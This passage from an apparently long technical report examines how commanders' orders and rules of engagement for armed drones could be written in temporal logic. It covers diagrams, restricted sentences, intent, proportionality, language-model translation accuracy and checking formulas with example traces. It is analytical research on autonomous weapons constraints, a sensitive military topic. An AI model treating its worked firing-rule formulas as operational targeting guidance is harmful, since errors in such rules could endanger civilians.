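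Henkel and colleagues consider their results favourable. They deliberately included many awkward cases, and they point out that industrial requirements mostly use the sentences people understood well. They also propose simple repairs, such as adding "immediately" or "persistently" where the formal meaning requires it. These would probably help with several of the phrases. But the study used letters instead of real requirements and tested no scopes, and they expect accuracy to be lower with more complex requirements. An awkward case that is rare in a car's requirements may also be the one that matters in a rule about releasing weapons, such as what happens if civilians are already there when the mission starts.

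### What diagrams show and hide

Diagrams avoid some of the trouble with words. The simplest is a timeline, with the mission running from left to right. For "No release until authorised", a bar labelled "no release" starts at the left edge and ends at a mark labelled "authorised", and everything to the right of the mark is blank.

This picture clearly shows that the restriction covers the whole period before the authorisation, which would help an author who might otherwise forget "always". But it shows a mission in which the authorisation arrives, so it could stand for either U or W, which differ only when the authorisation never arrives. The blank part means that the drone may release a weapon at any later time, even after the authorisation has lapsed, but a reader could easily think that other rules cover that period. The results for "once R becomes satisfied" suggest that people also make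 assumptions about the time before the diagram starts.

An automaton covers all the cases at once. But in a drawing of the two-state automaton described earlier for this order, only a missing arrow shows that a release while waiting is forbidden. The drawings for W and U differ only in whether the "waiting" circle has a double outline, which usually marks an accepting state. Menghi and colleagues inspected an automaton for each of their patterns by hand, yet the mismatch in past avoidance remained.

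Graphical mission editors let users place zones and waypoints on a map and connect them. A map suits orders about places, and users can quickly see if a no-strike zone is around the wrong village. Maps show time less clearly. An arrow between waypoints could mean a sequenced visit, an ordered visit or a strict ordered visit, and a line could mean one trip or an endless patrol. A drawn route may also be only one of several that the specification allows.

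There is less evidence for diagrams than for patterns. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* recommends using ltl2timeline, a tool that turns any LTL formula into a timeline, so that people without training can check formulas. The paper gives one example and does not report testing the timelines on readers. The example has the form p → X q, which concerns only the first two moments, so a reader who took the timeline for a rule that always applies would misunderstand it. FRET's diagrams have also appeared in demonstrations and case studies rather than reading tests. The most encouraging user test of a graphical front end is still the one for the ASQ-IT interface, although its users were asking questions rather than approving specifications.

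### What authors lose with a fixed set of sentences

A limited language can be easier to learn and test because it allows fewer kinds of sentence, and most requirements need only a few kinds. Mavridou and colleagues collected 391 requirements, most of them involving probabilities, and could express 334 (85%) in the extended FRETish. Five combinations of fields accounted for 70% of those.

The other 15% include some ordinary requirements. Most of the failures came from limits on time windows and on nesting one time operator inside another. FRETish can express "within 60 seconds", for example, but has no timing for a window that starts later, such as "between 30 and 60 seconds after the release, observe the target". Until the recent extension, it also could not express "infinitely often", so an author could not tell a drone to keep returning to a waypoint. FRETish cannot refer to "every drone"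 or "some drone" in a group either, and Farrell and colleagues needed extra variables to work around this in seven of their 28 requirements for the rover.

Menghi and colleagues report higher coverage, with patterns for 1,154 of 1,251 existing robot specifications (92%). However, they reached that figure after adding patterns to fit specifications the original catalogue had missed. The expanded catalogue might cover a smaller share of a new set of military orders.

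Military rules may also rely more on the harder parts of the language. Only 4% of the requirements that Mavridou and colleagues expressed used a scope, but a third of those from RTX did. Their partner found the low overall figure surprising, because modes are common in autonomous systems. Rules for a drone whose permission to fire depends on a "weapons hold" or "weapons free" mode would need scopes constantly. Henkel and colleagues left sentences with scopes out of their test, and the RTX partner thought beginners would find them difficult.

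An author whose order does not fit the language can choose the nearest available sentence, which states a slightly different rule, or split the order into several sentences, which the approver then has to combine. Both workarounds make the result harder to approve. FRET lets users group requirements as parents and children, but *Plenty to FRET About* notes that the grouping has no logical effect. An exception filed beneath a general ban on release therefore does not override the ban. Both apply in full, and users find any contradiction only if they run FRET's check on whether a system could meet the requirements.

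The author can also move the difficult part of a specification into a proposition. "The drone shall always satisfy (release => cleared)" is easy to read. It means that the drone releases a weapon only when it is cleared to do so. But if "cleared" means that an authorisation has arrived, nobody has withdrawn it and no civilians have been in view for 60 seconds, then most of the order is in the code that computes "cleared". The approver can understand the sentence and still not know when the drone may fire.

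## What a plain-language order leaves unstated

Somebody has to write the code behind a proposition such as "cleared", and the commander's order may not contain enough detail to write it. Military orders are incomplete by design, because commanders leave many decisions to subordinates and expect them to use their judgement. Planning software has only the formula, so people have to make those decisions before the mission starts.

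### How a military order works

A US Army order has five standard paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. Its tasks cover who must do what, when, where and why. The "why", or purpose, gets particular emphasis because a subordinate whose task becomes impossible can look for another way to serve that purpose. The commander also writes a short statement of intent, which gives the purpose of the whole operation and its end state, meaning the conditions that should exist when it is over.

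US Army doctrine tells commanders to describe the result they want and leave the method to subordinates. If the order stops fitting the situation, subordinates have a duty to act on their own initiative within the commander's intent, and they should depart from the order if they cannot reach the commander in time.

Rules of engagement set limits on all this. The US joint definition, quoted in the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), describes them as directives on the circumstances and limitations under which US forces will start or continue combat. The standing US rules are secret, but the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) contains a public menu of such rules. Four serving or retired officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the US wrote the handbook, which states that tasks come from separate operations orders, not from rules of engagement.

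A mission specification has to combine tasks, which mostly become goals with F ("eventually"), and rules of engagement, which mostly become restrictions with G ("always"). The mission's purpose has no obvious place in the formula. Suppose a commander wants a drone to watch a bridge so that no convoy crosses the river unseen. If a convoy heads for a ford upstream, a crew that knows the purpose will probably follow the convoy, but a drone whose formula covers only the bridge will stay where it is.

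### How often officers act as their commander intended

Officers often misjudge what their commander wants, even though they share a language, a doctrine and years of training. *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) measured this in four active-duty US Army battalions.

Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack, and had a week to turn it into a battalion order with a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander. The researchers next invented two surprises for each battalion. In one, a company could not complete its task but could still serve the battalion commander's wider aim. In the other, a company had finished its task easily and had to decide what to do next. The company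 commanders reasoned aloud on video about how they would respond. The battalion commanders, who had already given their own answers, watched the videos and judged whether the responses matched their intent.

The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 company commanders' responses (53%). Three of the 17 matched only by coincidence, because the company commander had misread the situation. Another three differed substantially from the battalion commander's own answer, but the battalion commander accepted them because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Without these six, the match rate was 11 out of 32, or 34%.

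Those who failed generally did not refer to the statement of intent. Some stuck to their assigned task when events elsewhere had made it pointless, and some refused to act without more information. In an account of the study for Military Review (2000), Shattuck reports no sign that company commanders did better the longer they had served under their battalion commander. Their time under that commander ranged from one week to 21 months. He adds that some commanders disagreed about the meaning of doctrinal terms such as "delay". Briefing the plans back had not exposed these differences, probably because the briefings covered the plan and the surprises fell outside it.

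With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. The researchers also chose situations that the written plan no longer covered, so the study does not measure how often officers misread an order that still fits. The 34% is not directly comparable with the error rates for LTL either, because a formula has one correct reading, while the standard here was one commander's judgement. The study does show that going back to plain English would not eliminate misunderstanding.

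Plans often don't fit the situation that arises. Shattuck and Woods cite an earlier field study of people working with an expert system, in which solving the problem correctly meant departing from the planned procedure in 78% of cases. They think commanders make matters worse by writing intent as a path, when doctrine calls for an end state. A detailed path doesn't help once something unexpected blocks it.

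LTL can prescribe a route or only a destination. F (w1 ∧ F (w2 ∧ F w3)) requires visiting three waypoints in order, while F w3 requires only reaching the last one. A subordinate given only the destination chooses a route using some knowledge of tactics and of the commander's habits. But a planner given F w3 may return any route that the other formulas allow, including one that the commander would have ruled out but never thought to mention.

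### The decisions hidden in one order

Even when nothing unexpected happens, an author has to settle questions that the order left open. Consider "Do not engage near the hospital unless fired upon." An officer could pass this on to a patrol as it stands. An author who wants to write it in LTL has to decide at least the following:

- **What must be near the hospital?** It could be the drone, its target or the area that the blast would reach.
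- **How near?** The limit might be 100 metres or 500, from the building or from the edge of its grounds.
- **What counts as engaging?** Cole and colleagues have separate rules for warning shots, disabling fire and attacks on military objectives.
- **Fired upon whom?** The drone, a patrol on the ground, allied troops and civilians are all possible answers. National laws differ on whom a force may defend.
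- **Fired upon by whom?** If any shot counts, then one gunman in the street lifts the restriction for every other target near the hospital.
- **For how long?** The permission might end with the shooting, when somebody calls off the engagement, or never.

The last question alone leads to several formulas. Let n mean that the drone's current target is within 300 metres of the hospital, f mean that this target is firing on friendly forces, and k mean that the commander calls off the engagement. As before, r means the drone releases a weapon.

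| When the permission ends | Formula | {n, f} {n, r} { } | {n, f} {n, k} {n, r} { } |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the firing stops | G((n ∧ ¬f) → ¬r) | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| When the commander calls off the engagement | ((¬(n ∧ r)) W f) ∧ G(k → ((¬(n ∧ r)) W f)) | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Never | (¬(n ∧ r)) W f | Allowed | Allowed |

The effect of the first formula depends heavily on how long a moment lasts. If each moment lasts one second, the drone may not fire at a gunman who has paused to reload. If each lasts 60 seconds, as in the surveillance missions of Humphrey and her co-authors, the pause might not register. The other two formulas have a different flaw. Both n and f refer to whichever target is current, so once one target has fired, the drone may attack another that has not.

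An author who wants the permission to last a minute after the most recent shot can avoid a long formula by redefining f as "this target has fired on friendly forces in the past 60 seconds". The first formula then works unchanged, but, as with "cleared", an approver who reads only the formula will miss this choice.

None of the three formulas matches what Cole and colleagues say about self-defence. In their handbook, force is generally authorised for as long as a hostile act or hostile intent continues, and hostile intent means the threat of an imminent attack. Force can therefore be permitted before the first shot and after the last one. Read literally, the hospital order forbids firing at a gunman who is taking aim at a patrol. An officer would probably assume that the order was not meant to override self-defence, because mission rules do not generally limit that right. A planner that joins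 all its formulas with "and" would apply the ban even in self-defence.

The handbook also restricts self-defence in ways the order does not mention. Forces may act in self-defence only if peaceful alternatives have failed, are unavailable or would not be enough, and the response must not exceed what the threat requires. A trained officer who hears "unless fired upon" would not demolish a hospital wing in response to one rifle shot. Each formula in the table would permit this unless another formula in the specification ruled it out.

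### Codification and concretisation

Some of these decisions are about logic, such as whether the permission lapses. Others are about what the words refer to, such as how many metres count as "near". Work on traffic law separates the two into codification, which turns the wording of a rule into a logical structure, and concretisation, which gives each proposition in that structure a definite test. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) takes this distinction from earlier research by Rizaldi and colleagues.

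Their method for codifying German traffic law splits a rule into a premise and a conclusion, looks for exceptions, and adds the negation of each to the premise. The finished rule has the form G(premise → conclusion). The hospital order fits this method well. The premise is "near the hospital", the exception is "fired upon", and the result is the first formula in the table.

Esterle and colleagues had more trouble with concretisation, which meant giving vague terms exact values. German law allows drivers to overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed than the other vehicle. A court had set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h, and they used the same number for cars because they had no other. They defined "dense" traffic as eight or more road users within 20 metres. In their tests, "near" meant 5 metres in the rule for merging lanes but 3 metres in the rule for a car being overtaken,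 so someone who learned the word from one rule would misread the other.

Such choices can change whether the same behaviour counts as compliant. Esterle and colleagues checked their rules against recordings of real traffic and found many more violations of the safe-distance rule than an earlier study had. They attribute the difference to including the driver's reaction time when calculating a safe distance, which set a stricter standard for "safe" under the same rule.

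The recordings also helped reveal errors in the definitions. Courts have spent decades deciding what traffic rules mean, and thousands of ordinary journeys are available for comparison. Someone writing military specifications has fewer such aids, since an order may apply to one hospital for one afternoon.

In G(c → ¬r), concretisation determines which sensor readings make c, the presence of a civilian, true. Suppose image-recognition software estimates the chance that a person in view is a civilian. If c becomes true at 50%, the drone may fire on somebody with an estimated 40% chance of being a civilian, which a threshold of 5% would forbid. Whoever writes the specification must also decide whether c covers people inside a building that the sensors cannot see into, or a civilian who has picked up a rifle. Under the law of armed conflict, as Cole and colleagues summarise it, civilians lose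 their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities.

The LTL experiments described earlier tested codification almost exclusively. A proposition such as "the red light is on" needs no interpretation, so the error rates from those studies don't include mistakes about what a proposition means.

### Turning rules of engagement into constraints

Rules of engagement are already partly formal. The handbook by Cole and colleagues numbers each rule and marks blanks with the word "SPECIFY", much like the placeholders in specification patterns. One rule permits attacks on declared hostile forces within an area the drafter specifies. Another partly defines "identified" by requiring visual identification of a target together with a chosen number or combination of other methods, such as thermal imaging or the target's flight path.

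Under the handbook's approach, commanders must assume that they have no authority for an action the rules do not address, apart from self-defence, whereas an LTL specification lets the drone do anything that no formula forbids. A drafter who copied only the prohibitions into LTL would therefore permit too much. Nor can the drafter copy the permissions one by one, because "may attack" rules out no trace. The drafter has to combine them into a single restriction such as G(r → (p1 ∨ p2 ∨ p3)), where r means release and each p describes one case in which the rules permit it. If the drafter forgets a case, the drone will withhold a release that the rules permit, which is usually a safer error than forgetting a prohibition.

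Some permissions also take effect only after a named commander activates them. The activation may cover one case, a fixed period, a particular area or a whole mission, and each needs its own propositions or formula for when the permission ends.

The best-known attempt to build such rules into a weapon is the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed in the late 2000s. This software sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the weapon. It stores the laws of war and the rules of engagement as constraints that either prohibit force or oblige the robot to use it. An attack can go ahead only if it breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. In one of the team's simulations, the governor stopped a drone from attacking enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery.

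A ban on strikes near cemeteries is easy to codify, and a map supplies most of the concretisation. The proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". It is also easy to codify, as G(r → ¬x), where x means that the expected harm would be excessive, but x is much harder to concretise.

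Cole and colleagues include a model checklist for attacks, which shows where the difficulty begins. The table covers six of its questions.

| Question before an attack | What a machine would need to answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the target on a no-strike or restricted list? | An up-to-date list and a reliable identification |
| Do the rules permit any collateral damage? | A setting that somebody chooses in advance |
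| Would destroying the target now bring a definite military advantage? | A judgement about the enemy's plans and the commander's |
| Would another target bring the same advantage with less risk to civilians? | A comparison between possible attacks |
| Has the force taken all feasible precautions? | A standard for what is feasible |
| Would the expected civilian harm be excessive? | A way to weigh harm against advantage |

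The first two questions can become ordinary propositions. The final question is harder to formalize because there is no agreed unit for comparing civilian deaths with the value of destroying a bridge. That value also changes with the wider battle. A bridge that the enemy needs this afternoon may be worthless tomorrow, even if the bridge and the people beside it haven't changed.

LTL also cannot express the question about other targets, because a formula applies to one trace at a time and cannot state that no other available plan would have harmed fewer people. Software outside the formula can search for the least harmful plan, and Arkin's governor did something similar when it compared weapons and release positions. But such a search needs a number for how much harm each target would justify, and a person has to choose it.

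The checklist ends with a duty to keep monitoring and to reassess the attack if circumstances change. An answer a commander gives before take-off may therefore be out of date by the time the drone is ready to fire.

Commanders can avoid some of the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage by setting stricter limits than the law requires. The options Cole and colleagues list include banning any attack with foreseeable collateral damage, banning attacks likely to harm a specified number or class of people, such as children, and ordering that certain targets be disabled instead of destroyed. These limits are far easier to write as formulas, though most still rely on a forecast of who will be hurt. A total ban on foreseeable civilian harm leaves nothing to weigh, but it also rules out some lawful attacks. A numerical limit does not replace the proportionality rule, because an attack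 expected to kill one civilian can respect a limit of two and still be excessive if the target has very little military value.

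## Translating orders into formulas with language models

Once people have settled what an order means, they may not have to write the formula themselves. Language models, the software behind chatbots, can translate ordinary English into LTL, so a commander could give orders as usual without learning operators, patterns or restricted sentences. Someone may still need to understand the formula, depending on how often the translation is wrong and who would notice.

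### From a sentence to a plan

The correct formula for the order "Never enter the no-strike zone, and hold fire until headquarters clears you" is G ¬z ∧ ((¬r) W a), using the propositions of the running example. The table shows how software turns the order into a flight plan, and one thing that can go wrong at each step.

| Step | Result for this order | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Find the propositions | "enter the no-strike zone", "fire", "headquarters clears you" | Overlooking the first phrase, so that the ban on entering disappears |
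| Link them to the map and sensors | z, r and a | Linking "clears you" to clearance for take-off |
| Choose the operators | "Never" becomes G ¬, and "until" becomes W | Choosing U instead of W |
| Build the formula | G ¬z ∧ ((¬r) W a) | Building (¬z ∧ ¬r) W a |
| Check the syntax | The formula is valid | Passing a valid formula with the wrong meaning |
| Plan | A route that satisfies the formula | Following a wrong formula exactly |

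The linking error is the hardest to see because the formula looks the same as the correct one. If a means clearance for take-off instead of authorisation to attack, it is true from the start and the drone may fire immediately. The building error puts both restrictions under the "until", so the trace { } {a} {z} { } satisfies the formula and the drone may enter the zone once headquarters has authorised an attack. A syntax check would catch a missing bracket but none of the errors in the first four rows.

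Some systems carry out these steps separately, and others ask one model for the finished formula. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) calls finding the propositions "lifting" and linking them "grounding". It separates both from translation itself, which covers the operators and structure of the formula.

### Valid syntax and correct meaning

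A formula has valid syntax if software can read it. It has the correct meaning if it allows exactly the same traces as the intended formula, which is called semantic equivalence. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) defines a translator's accuracy as the probability that its output is equivalent in this sense to the formula the user intended.

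In a test, a program can compare the model's formula with a reference formula prepared in advance to represent the intended meaning. A real mission has no reference formula, and a commander cannot determine from a model's accuracy on test sentences whether its formula for that mission is right.

Translators can produce far more formulas with valid syntax than formulas with the right meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) describes a translator trained on requirements from 13 fields, including aerospace, robotics and medical devices. It first writes stilted English ("always, if p, then eventually q"), which a program converts into LTL. Other software looks for formulas that no trace can satisfy or that every trace satisfies, and tries to repair them. Of the final outputs, 93.7% had valid syntax, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference formula. The automatic checks missed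 71.6% of the wrong formulas, so more than half of all outputs passed the checks but had the wrong meaning.

Quansah and Bonnah sorted 100 of these undetected errors by hand. In 41, the model grouped the parts of the formula wrongly, as in the building error above. In 28, it confused U with W or another related operator, and in 17 it used a wrong proposition, left one out or invented one. Students also make many of these mistakes.

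Designers can guarantee that a translator produces valid syntax. Schön and colleagues did this with a small classifier that selects answers from a list instead of writing text. It answers fixed questions, such as whether the order names a place to avoid and which place that is, and a program assembles the answers into a formula. The formula is always valid, but if the questions don't cover what the user meant, it will mean something else. If the classifier finds nothing that fits, the program returns the formula "true", which every trace satisfies. Schön and colleagues chose this default arbitrarily, to keep the output valid. On an armed drone, it would be a specification with no restrictions, and refusing the order would be much safer.

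### How accurate current models are

Schön and colleagues compared their classifier with other small models that can run on board a robot, and with two large models that run in data centres, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They used three test sets:

- Open APs: 678 instructions for a robot that visits numbered places, carries objects and takes photos.
- Unseen Patterns: 1,992 sentences about five colours, with formula structures that the small models had not met in training.
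- Mine Rover: 599 commands for a rover that inspects an underground mine and sets explosive charges.

The table gives the share of outputs that were equivalent to the reference formula.

| Translator | Open APs | Unseen Patterns | Mine Rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| On-board classifier | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
| Best small language model with extra training | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |

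The large models had one run each, and GPT-6 Astra ran at a low reasoning setting, so it may do better at a higher one. Small language models without extra training did far worse, with none above 58% on any test set. The small translators matter for military use because a drone may lose its link to a data centre. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, the classifier took about a second per instruction on the first and third test sets.

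An accuracy of 97% means one wrong formula in about 36. If errors were independent, a mission with 20 such commands would be entirely right only 57% of the time. Wording also affects accuracy. A language model had paraphrased the 599 rover commands to make them more natural, and the classifier did better, at about 99%, on two other sets of rover commands that had not been paraphrased this way. Schön and colleagues say that instructions written by people are scarce, so nobody can be sure how well the scores apply to an officer speaking in a hurry.

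The reference formulas may also be wrong for some orders. Both the Open APs catalogue and the rover's reference formulas express "stay out of p until q" as (¬p) U q, with strong until. This may do little harm when q is a place that the robot can reach by itself. But a translator that has learned this convention would turn "No release until authorised" into (¬r) U a, which requires the authorisation to come. A translator that used weak until (W), which does not require it, would be marked wrong on these tests.

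When Schön and colleagues ran the same trained small language models on a laptop and on the Raspberry Pi, the formulas agreed for only 84% to 99% of the test sentences, because tiny differences in arithmetic can change which of two nearly tied symbols a model chooses. If somebody approves a formula after a trial on one computer, another computer may therefore produce a different formula from the same order. The classifier gave identical formulas on both machines.

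### Exceptions and permissions

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* used 15 harder requirements, taken from real software documents, and had the models define their own propositions. Six models, all older than the two large ones above, translated each requirement five times, and the researchers marked the 450 formulas by hand. GPT 5.2 was right on the first try 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro Preview 81%, Claude Opus 4.5 75%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 73%, Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 69% and GPT 5-mini 63%.

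First-try success varied more between requirements than between models, ranging from 17% to 100% depending on the requirement. The researchers' difficulty ratings were a poor guide. Every model always succeeded on one requirement rated "hard", which told a system to keep retrying until one of several things happened. The lowest rate, 17%, was for a requirement rated "medium", which allowed a manual override except under two named conditions. Four of the six models got it wrong on all five attempts.

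The usual error was to reverse the "if … then". For the drone, the equivalent order is "Release is permitted except when civilians are in view". With p for "release is permitted", the formula should be G(c → ¬p). The models' version corresponds to G(¬c → p), which grants permission when no civilians are in view but doesn't rule it out when they are. If the translator also replaced p with r, the release itself, the formula would require the drone to fire whenever it saw no civilians.

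The second-worst result, 27%, was for a rule that the person who starts a call may talk and the others may only listen. Many of the formulas kept only half of the rule. Rules of engagement consist largely of permissions, exceptions and limits on who may do what, so these two failures matter more to a commander than the average score.

Almost none of the errors were invalid syntax. The researchers recorded two such cases, compared with 32 formulas that left out part of the requirement and 23 that could be true when the requirement was violated. The models also tended to combine several conditions into one proposition, which hides them from an approver, as "cleared" did earlier.

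The marking may have been generous in places. For one requirement, GPT 5.2 gave the formula without G used in the earlier timeline example, which has the form p → X q. The markers counted every answer to that requirement as correct. Unless the requirement concerned only the start, they accepted the most common error people make when writing LTL.

### Linking words to the map

That study did not require the models to connect their propositions to a machine. English and colleagues tested this step with VLTL-Bench, a benchmark set in three invented worlds: a warehouse, a search-and-rescue site and a city's traffic lights. When the propositions in each sentence were already marked, the best system wrote every formula correctly in all three worlds.

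Linking the propositions went much worse. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, correctly linked every proposition in at most 60% of the search-and-rescue sentences, 46% of the traffic sentences and 13% of the warehouse sentences. Larger current models would probably do better. The warehouse sentences also use odd names, such as "long chair" for a bench and "glass for alcoholic beverage" for a wine glass. But soldiers also have their own names for things, so a translator must work out, for example, which building on the map is "the old school".

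The search-and-rescue world deliberately includes a misleading robot action, "avoid", so "avoid the gas leak" names a proposition and does not by itself mean "never go near the gas leak". A drone's software could have the same problem with "avoid the zone". If the translator treats avoiding as an action to carry out at some point, the drone can comply by steering round the zone once.

With all the steps combined, the best system scored between 46% and 60%. These scores probably overstate how often the formulas had the right meaning. They appear to come from a test with two traces per sentence, in which a formula passes if it accepts the good trace and rejects the bad one. For "No release until authorised", the good trace might be { } {c} {a} {a, r} { } and the bad one { } {r} {a} { }. Both (¬r) W a and (¬r) U a pass, although only the second requires authorisation to happen eventually. In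 the warehouse, 46% of the formulas passed although the software had linked at most 13% of the sentences correctly, which suggests that many wrong formulas passed.

### Why the scores differ so much

Published accuracy ranges from below 10% to nearly 100%, partly because the models differ and partly because the tests do. English and colleagues measured 99.9% accuracy for NL2TL, a translator from 2023, on two older collections of short robot commands, while Quansah and Bonnah measured 6.8% on their requirements. NL2TL is too old for these results to reveal much about what models can do today, but they show how different the two tasks are.

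Short navigation commands come in few varieties. Eight patterns cover 674 of the 678 reference formulas in Open APs, and the propositions appear almost word for word in a command such as "visit street 5, then house 4". In the tests where NL2TL did so well, the propositions were already marked.

Contextual requirements come with a list of definitions, such as p for "lane departure detected", and the translator must decide which ones the sentence refers to. When Quansah and Bonnah withheld the definitions, their own system's accuracy fell from 27.8% to 19.3%. Their formulas also nest operators up to 22 levels deep, and the translator can misplace a bracket at each level.

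They also tested general-purpose models from 2024, and the best reached 15.4% when given five worked examples. That result is too old to show that current models fail on such requirements. The 74% that Claude Opus 5.5 scored on unfamiliar, deeply nested formulas suggests a large improvement, although the sentences in that test were about colours and required no specialist knowledge.

The order "Go to waypoint 3 and stay out of the zone" resembles the navigation commands. A rule about who may authorise a release, under what conditions and with what exceptions, is much closer to the contextual requirements. A supplier could truthfully claim 97% accuracy for a translator on the first kind of order while its accuracy on the second remained unknown.

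### A swarm in which experts write the rules

In Chen and colleagues' firefighting and rescue swarm, experts rather than a language model wrote the LTL formula, working in advance from emergency plans for a chemical plant. The system's language model works at a lower level, breaking a task such as putting out an electrical fire into steps that the robots can perform.

The operator can type or speak to the model to guide its plans. The screen shows what the cameras have recognised, the candidate plans for each task (about three in the trial with real robots) and a diagram of each mission's progress through its automaton. The operator corrects labels, picks or edits a plan, drags tasks from one robot to another and draws areas to search. In one case the software labelled green smoke as a resource, and an expert relabelled it as a toxic gas fire. A person can catch this kind of error, where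 a proposition is matched to the wrong object, by looking at the picture.

Chen and colleagues tried the system on 18 volunteers, three of them specialists. Compared with planning by hand, it cut the time non-specialists needed from 101 to 48 seconds and raised the average quality score of the plans from 7.9 to 9.0. Interventions fell by 77%. The paper's summary also reports a 49% fall in physiological stress, but that figure comes from a workload questionnaire. The results section reports a fall in stress of about 11%, based on heart rate and skin measurements.

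These are good results for usability, but the team did not measure whether the volunteers understood the temporal rules or the automaton diagram. The specialists intervened more often than the others (1.1 times on average against 0.3) and ended up with better plans (9.8 against 9.0). Three people are too few to settle the matter, but we would expect this pattern if non-specialists accept proposals they cannot judge. Removing human review altogether lowered plan quality from 9.8 to 5.9.

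Experts can also write incorrect formulas. According to the paper, the formula puts rescuing trapped or poisoned people before all other tasks. The printed clause for this has the form G(casualty U rescue). By the standard definition of U, this requires either a casualty or a rescue in progress at every moment, so a plant where everybody is safe violates it. The robots could also put out a fire first without violating the formula. The team reports deriving a task order from the formula that does put rescue first, so the software may have run a different version. The 18 volunteers worked with labels and plans, so they would have had little chance of noticing the error.

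### Voice commands from a closed list

*Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that turns spoken orders into a short form instead of a formula. The interface converts speech into text, and a small language model then fills in an action, the drone or team that should perform it, any details and a confidence score. The action must be one of 13, such as inspect, survey, go to, land or abort, and anything else becomes "unknown".

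The software then applies fixed rules. It rejects any action that the drone cannot perform at that moment, such as landing when it is not flying. It asks the operator to repeat a command if the model's confidence is low and to confirm it if confidence is moderate. Critical commands, such as abort, need confirmation at any confidence level.

Ameri and colleagues tested the interface on synthetic speech in 11 accents. The software got both the action and the addressee right for 70.5% of commands in clear audio and 62.9% with background noise. It identified the addressee less reliably than the action (75% versus 91.5% in clear audio). Speech recognition transcribed "drone two" as "drone too" and "red" as "read", and a step that corrects such confusions raised the figures by about 20 percentage points.

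These scores are lower than those of the best LTL translators, but operators can spot this kind of error. Anyone can tell whether "drone three, survey" is what they just said, even if they don't know logic, and the confirmation request comes while the operator still remembers the order.

However, the list contains no "until", "never" or "unless", so an operator can send a drone somewhere but cannot tell it to hold fire until headquarters authorises an attack. Somebody would have to build such rules into the planning software beforehand, and would face all the difficulties of writing them in LTL.

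### From writing to approving

Translation by a language model largely removes the commander's need to know temporal logic when writing formulas. Researchers who knew LTL got 28% of their formulas wrong in the 2021 tests, while Claude Opus 5.5 got 3% to 26% of sentences wrong, depending on the test set. The tasks differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a current model may well write better formulas than most of the people who would otherwise write them.

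Someone still has to decide whether to accept the translated formula. This is validation, the task on which people scored 45% and 65% in the Lincoln Laboratory experiments. Translation does not make validation easier, because the wrong formulas that pass the automatic checks are valid and resemble the right one.

If a model produces several candidate formulas, someone still has to pick the right one. According to the study of 15 requirements, that person would probably need some familiarity with temporal logic. The chance that at least one of five attempts was right was between 87% and 93%, depending on the model. The models' answers also varied from one attempt to the next. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the most consistent, gave formulas of the same structure in 67% of pairs of attempts, while GPT 5.2, the most accurate, did so in only 37%. Some of the differing formulas were equivalent, but an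 approver who cannot read LTL cannot tell which.

Automation also removes a person from the process. A staff officer or engineer who writes a formula has to think about what the order means, and can ask whether the authorisation is certain to come. The translator of Schön and colleagues is designed to work without asking the user for clarification, so it settles any ambiguity in the order silently. The approver may then be the first person to consider the formula, and will need a way to test it that does not depend on reading it.

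## Checking a specification without reading the formula

A commander who cannot read a formula such as (¬r) W a can still say whether a drone that fires twice has disobeyed an order to fire once. Software can determine exactly whether a given trace satisfies a given formula, so its answer can be compared with the commander's. Some tools therefore ask the approver about events instead of formulas. Others translate the formula back into English, and some search for faults without involving the approver.

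### Asking about a course of events

Suppose a translator turns the order "Release exactly once" into two candidate formulas, the correct (¬r) U (r ∧ X G ¬r) and the common mistake F(r ∧ X G ¬r). Software can search for a distinguishing trace, a sequence of events that one formula allows and the other forbids. For a finite mission, the author replaces X with weak next (N), and each formula becomes a small automaton that only counts releases.

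| Releases by the end of the mission | (¬r) U (r ∧ N G ¬r) | F(r ∧ N G ¬r) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| One | Allowed | Allowed |
| Two or more | Forbidden | Allowed |

The second candidate means only "release at least once", because every finite mission with a release has a last release. The candidates disagree only in the bottom row, and the shortest trace that reaches it is {r} {r}. The software can ask the commander about this trace in plain language: "The drone releases a weapon, then releases another, and the mission ends. Has it obeyed your order?" If the answer is no, the second candidate is wrong.

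A commander can choose between U and W by the same method, by deciding whether a mission is acceptable if the authorisation never comes and the drone never fires. A commander who accepts that mission has chosen W, without needing to know that either operator exists.

*NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, September 2026) automates the search for such traces. Four generators, made from two language models at two settings each, translate the same sentence into LTLf. Software turns every formula into an automaton and then builds two "difference automata" for each candidate formula. One accepts the traces that only this candidate allows. The other accepts the traces that this candidate forbids but at least one of the others allows. The software picks up to five short traces from each difference automaton that together cover as much of it as possible. A language model judges whether the original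 sentence permits each trace, and the generators use the verdicts to revise their formulas. The cycle ends when the candidates largely agree and need few corrections.

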